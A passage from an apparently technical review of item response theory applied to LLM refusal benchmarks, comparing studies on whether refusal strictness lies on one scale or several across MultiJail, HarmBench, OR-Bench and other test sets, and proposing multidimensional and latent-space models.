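By the formula above, two equal-sized domains would give MultiJail's ratio of 7.37 if strictness in one correlated with strictness in the other at 0.76, and XSafety's ratio of 3.31 if the correlation were 0.54. MultiJail's result therefore shows that one general tendency accounts for much of the variation, but it still allows sizeable differences between domains. XSafety's lower ratio may partly reflect chance, because each model answered each XSafety prompt only once but each MultiJail prompt ten times.

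Residual correlations (Q3) on MultiJail were low, averaging 0.027 for two prompts in the same category and 0.004 for two in different categories. Zhang and colleagues compare these averages with the 0.2 cutoff, but that cutoff is meant for individual pairs. If one pair in ten had a Q3 of 0.27 and the rest had zero, the average would still be 0.027. Small correlations also add up over many prompts. In a category of 18 prompts, an average of 0.027 makes the variance of the summed residuals 1.46 times (1 + 17 × 0.027) what it would be if the prompts were independent. A standard error for the category score that assumes independence would then be about 20% too small.

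The model pool is a larger concern, because it contains only 16 distinct models and the versions of Grok without reasoning were far less safe than almost all the others. A group of models that fails on many kinds of prompt can make results on all those prompts correlate, even if the remaining models have different weaknesses. Repeating the analysis without Grok would show how much the ratio depends on this family.

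Zhang and colleagues also cite research that found a single direction in a model's activations can control refusal. More recent work complicates this finding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that different kinds of refusal have distinct internal representations, but that strengthening any of them makes a model refuse more in general. According to *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety share a commitment to refuse, and the features specific to each type emerge in the model's final layers.

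This research describes how one model produces a refusal, whereas unidimensionality is about how models differ from each other. Two models could share the same internal refusal mechanism but have learned to apply it to different topics.

### HarmBench's three kinds of prompt

The strongest evidence against a single scale comes from HarmBench. Of the 398 prompts that Stewart and colleagues analyzed, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 put the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Several eigenvalues after the first were larger than those random answers with the same pass rates would produce. The researchers then compared how well different item response models predicted a held-back fifth of the answers.

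| Model | Scales | Fitted quantities | Held-out log-loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single scale (3PL) | 1 | 1,275 | 0.322 |
| Scales found from the answers | 2 | 1,754 | 0.287 |
| Scales found from the answers | 3 | 2,631 | 0.284 |
| Scales found from the answers | 10 | 8,770 | 0.284 |
| Direct, contextual and copyright prompts | 3 | 1,039 | 0.258 |
| Seven harm topics, including copyright | 7 | 1,363 | 0.255 |

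The model with three named scales predicted better than the best single-scale model in all five random splits of the data. The comparison uses the 3PL because the single-scale 2PL did not fit properly, but separate scales improved the Rasch model's predictions by about as much.

Predicting the average pass rate of 67% for every answer would give a log-loss of about 0.63, and the single scale roughly halves that. The geometric mean of the probability given to the actual answer is 53% for this constant forecast, 72% for the single scale and 77% for the three scales. A single scale therefore predicts fairly well, but it misses a pattern that the scales for the three types of prompt capture.

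Copyright prompts account for most of the three-scale model's 0.064 improvement in log-loss. In that model, strictness on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with strictness on contextual requests but only at 0.451 with performance on copyright prompts, which is unsurprising because copyright prompts mostly test memorization. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, giving direct and contextual requests separate scales lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. Averaged over all 398 prompts, that gain would be about 0.011, roughly a sixth of the original improvement.

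The remaining gain is small, but it appeared in all five splits. Stewart and colleagues note that it doesn't prove that there are two distinct tendencies. Contextual prompts are longer, for instance, so a model's ability to follow a long text could affect whether it produces a harmful answer. Even so, a correlation of 0.785 is low enough to matter for individual models. If strictness on each type has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between a model's two values has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − 0.785)), or 0.66. That is larger than 0.58, the smallest shift a well-designed 40-prompt test can detect.

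### Developers compared within prompt types

Differences between developers also suggest that refusals lie on more than one scale. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models within each type of prompt instead of on one overall estimate, the number of prompts flagged for differential item functioning fell from 13 to one. A second method, logistic regression, flagged 17 prompts before the change and two after.

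A single θ that blends strictness across prompt types could produce this pattern. Suppose one developer's models are stricter than another's on copyright and more lenient on direct requests. Models from the two developers with the same θ will then differ on many prompts of both types. Estimating strictness separately for each type removes these differences, because the models being compared are then equally strict on that type.

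Stewart and colleagues warn against concluding that the developers don't differ. They estimate strictness on each type of prompt from the same prompts they are testing. If one developer's models refuse nearly all copyright prompts more readily, their estimated strictness on copyright rises, and no single prompt stands out. The drop from 13 to one suggests that the differences belong to whole types of prompt rather than to a few odd ones, but it doesn't show whether refusal policy, memorization or something else causes them.

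Some smaller differences remain. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of flagged prompts fell only from 94 to 50, which is well above what chance would produce. When the researchers instead matched models within the seven harm topics, two prompts about cybercrime still exceeded the stricter cutoff.

### Eight test sets together

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a separate scale to each of their test sets and argued that comparing validity across safety benchmarks makes little sense, because the benchmarks target different harms. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how far such benchmarks overlap by estimating θ for 134 models on each of eight test sets and running a factor analysis on the estimates.

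One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They also fitted multidimensional models directly to the answers, but the best number of factors depended on which criterion they used.

| Criterion | Result | Factors favored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFI (improvement over a model with no correlations, ideally above 0.95) | 0.88 with two factors, 0.97 with three | 3 |
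| RMSEA (misfit to the correlations, ideally below 0.06) | 0.32 with one factor, never below 0.06 | None |
| Parallel analysis, factor version | Three eigenvalues above chance | 3 |
| Parallel analysis, principal components version | Two eigenvalues above chance | 2 |
| BIC, fitted to single answers | Lowest with two factors | 2 |
| Prediction of held-out models, fitted to single answers | Still improving with four factors | No clear limit |

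Each added factor improves prediction less than the one before. The second raises the log-likelihood per answer by 0.022, the third by 0.010 and the fourth by 0.003. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider at least two factors well established but say they can't clearly decide between two and three.

These results are weaker evidence about refusals than the gap between 47% and 77% suggests. TruthfulQA doesn't test refusals, so a separate factor for truthfulness isn't evidence against a single refusal scale. Surprisingly, the harmful requests in Do-Not-Answer ended up on the same factor as TruthfulQA, which was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). This may be because the classifier for Do-Not-Answer also accepts harmless answers that don't refuse, such as ones that correct a false claim.

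The contextual harm factor may be an artifact of the scoring. It is based on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, although AdvBench consists mostly of blunt requests with little context. These are the only two of the eight sets scored by phrase matching, so models that decline in unusual words would score badly on both. That could make the two sets correlate even if models treated their prompts quite differently. Rescoring both sets with a language model as the judge would test this explanation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of a statistical pattern rather than validated concepts.

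### Why opposite loadings support a common threshold

HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and the hard part of OR-Bench define the refusal strictness factor, with OR-Bench at the opposite end from the other three. Models' θ estimates on HarmBench correlate at 0.89 with those on SORRY-Bench, and both sets of estimates correlate negatively with those on OR-Bench (between −0.67 and −0.77).

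The correlations are negative only because OR-Bench gives credit for answering. They become positive when every refusal is scored as 1. Models that refuse a larger share of harmful requests also refuse a larger share of harmless ones, as they would if each model applied one threshold to both. The harmful and harmless sets therefore lie, to a good approximation, at opposite ends of a single scale.

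Signal detection theory shows what the alternative would look like. From the definitions of sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c),

z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c,

where H and F are the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. A higher d′ raises H and lowers F, while a higher c lowers both. If models differed mainly in sensitivity, those that refused more harmful requests would refuse fewer harmless ones.

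If c and d′ vary independently across models, the correlation between z(H) and z(F) is

r = (V_c − V_d)/(V_c + V_d),

where V_c is the variance of c and V_d is the variance of d′/2. Sensitivity's share of the total variance is then (1 − r)/2. Treating the θ estimates as rough substitutes for z(H) and z(F), correlations of 0.67 and 0.77 give shares of 17% and 12%. Differences in threshold would account for the rest. This calculation is only approximate, since errors in the θ estimates weaken the correlations and so inflate sensitivity's share.

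A model can have the same refusal threshold for harmful and harmless prompts but different thresholds for different topics. All three test sets mix many topics, so the correlations between them can't show whether models with a higher threshold for drugs also have a higher one for weapons.

### Averages of opposed test sets

An average of several test sets is harder to reproduce from a short test when the sets reward opposite behavior, as reversing OR-Bench showed earlier. For each of seven averages, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the mean correlation between its sets and how well 25 adaptively chosen prompts could reproduce its ranking of models. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.93. The table shows six of the seven averages.

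| Sets in the average | Mean correlation between sets | Agreement with full ranking, 25 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Do-Not-Answer, TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight, original scoring | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Health-ORSC, OR-Bench, TruthfulQA | −0.16 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench, original scoring | −0.18 | 0.79 |

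Averages that mix scoring directions measure strictness poorly, but they are the better score when an evaluator wants to know how well models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call such averages incoherent, which seems too harsh for this use. If the harmful and harmless sets have equal weight, differences in threshold largely cancel, leaving mostly differences in sensitivity. Models differ less in sensitivity than in threshold, so ranking them by sensitivity takes more prompts.

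### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between the MultiJail and HarmBench studies is about criteria. Zhang and colleagues asked whether one factor was dominant, and chose to fit one global scale based on the eigenvalues. Stewart and colleagues asked whether additional scales improved predictions. The same data can pass the first test of unidimensionality and fail the second. For example, by the earlier formula, two equal-sized groups of prompts with the correlation Stewart and colleagues found between direct and contextual requests would have an eigenvalue ratio of about 8.3, higher than MultiJail's. The MultiJail answers are public, so someone could fit separate scales for its harm categories and compare predictions in the same way.

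The prompts differ too. A quarter of HarmBench consists of copyright prompts, which depend on memorized text, whereas MultiJail consists of questions about harmful or offensive topics. Removing the copyright prompts brings the two results much closer. The eight test sets cover the widest range, including truthfulness, so it would be surprising if one factor explained them all.

The HarmBench pool may also exaggerate the role of copyright, because it ranges from small open models to GPT-5.1 and larger models tend to memorize more text. MultiJail has only 16 models, all commercial, so a modest second factor would be hard to detect.

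Scoring may add further differences. Stewart and colleagues require full marks, so their scores depend more on how a model words its refusals than scores under Zhang and colleagues' more lenient cutoff do. If a model words its refusals differently for direct and contextual prompts, that difference could be mistaken for a second kind of strictness.

### Separate scales for each domain

The simplest remedy is to estimate a threshold for each domain and report them side by side. In the example with drugs and weapons, this would show a rise of 1 for drugs and no change for weapons, whatever the mix of prompts. This approach requires choosing the domains in advance and having enough informative prompts in each. HarmBench's smallest topic has 22 prompts. Even if all 22 had a discrimination of 1.5 and lay at the model's threshold, the thresholds of two model versions on that topic would have to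 differ by about 0.8 to be statistically distinguishable.

A multidimensional item response model can make better use of small domains. It replaces the single θ with several:

P(refuse) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d),

where each a shows how strongly the prompt depends on one kind of strictness, and d sets how readily models refuse it overall. In a confirmatory model, the analyst decides in advance which θ each prompt depends on. In an exploratory model, every prompt can depend on every θ, and the fit determines the pattern.

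Confirmatory models are the safer choice given the number of language models now available. On HarmBench, the exploratory model with three scales predicted worse than the confirmatory one (0.284 against 0.258), although it includes the confirmatory model as a special case. It had to estimate 2,631 quantities from 81 language models, while the confirmatory model had to estimate 1,039. Its scales are also hard to name, because the analyst can rotate them into a different set that gives the same predictions.

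When strictness in one domain correlates with strictness in another, a confirmatory model uses answers in both to estimate each. This reduces noise but can hide the very change an evaluator is looking for. Suppose two domains correlate at 0.785 and only the second one changes, by one unit. If the model's strictness in the first domain is known accurately and the prompts in the second provide an information of 5, the estimated change is about

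5 / (5 + 1/(1 − 0.785²)) = 0.66.

The estimate is too low because the fitted model treats large gaps between the two domains as unlikely. When comparing versions, it is therefore worth also reporting a separate estimate for each domain, based only on that domain's prompts.

Another option is to keep a general θ and add a departure δ for each domain:

P(refuse) = σ(a(θ + δ_domain − b)).

Zhang and colleagues used the same structure for languages. If the departures sum to zero for each model, θ is an equally weighted average over domains, so it no longer depends on how many prompts come from each. An evaluator who considers some domains more important can explicitly choose different weights.

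Adding dimensions to an item response model doesn't guarantee a good fit. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), a study of university grades, simulated data with two dimensions and fitted a multidimensional model. On average, 46 of the 190 pairs of courses still had excessive residual correlations, more than in its one-dimensional cases. The study suggests that the estimation didn't separate the two dimensions well.

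### Maps of models and prompts

Domains chosen in advance may miss the differences that matter. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a latent space item response model to look for such differences without naming them first. It places every language model and every item on a map and subtracts the distance between them from the logit. Applied to refusals, it would be

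logit P(refuse) = θ − b − distance.

A model with θ = 2 would have an 82% probability of refusing a prompt with b = 0 at a distance of 0.5, but a 38% probability if the distance were 2.5. Models that are relatively likely to refuse one prompt are also relatively likely to refuse others close to it on the map.

Luo and colleagues tried this on capability benchmarks, mainly the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks. In a sample of 100 models, adding the map lowered the held-out log-loss from 0.354 to 0.332, even though the comparison model already had separate effects for each task and correct answer. The method can also distinguish models with similar totals. Two of the 1,348 models in the main analysis differed by 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but exactly one of them was right on 2,158 items.

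The researchers also found that a cluster on the map may have little to do with skill. In one yes-or-no task, a model got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while another did the reverse. The map separated the "Yes" items from the "No" items, probably because some models favor one word. In a separate experiment on four benchmarks, items with the same correct option clustered more strongly when the researchers scored the option's letter instead of its text, although the prompts were identical. A refusal judge that relies on set phrases could create similar clusters of models that happen to decline in the same words.

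Removing such a pattern from the scores doesn't necessarily correct them. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the option letters, agreement between their ranking of 17 models and the ranking from full-text scoring fell from 0.98 to 0.88. An evaluator who finds a cluster of prompts on a refusal map should read the models' answers to those prompts before treating the cluster as a domain or adjusting any model's θ.
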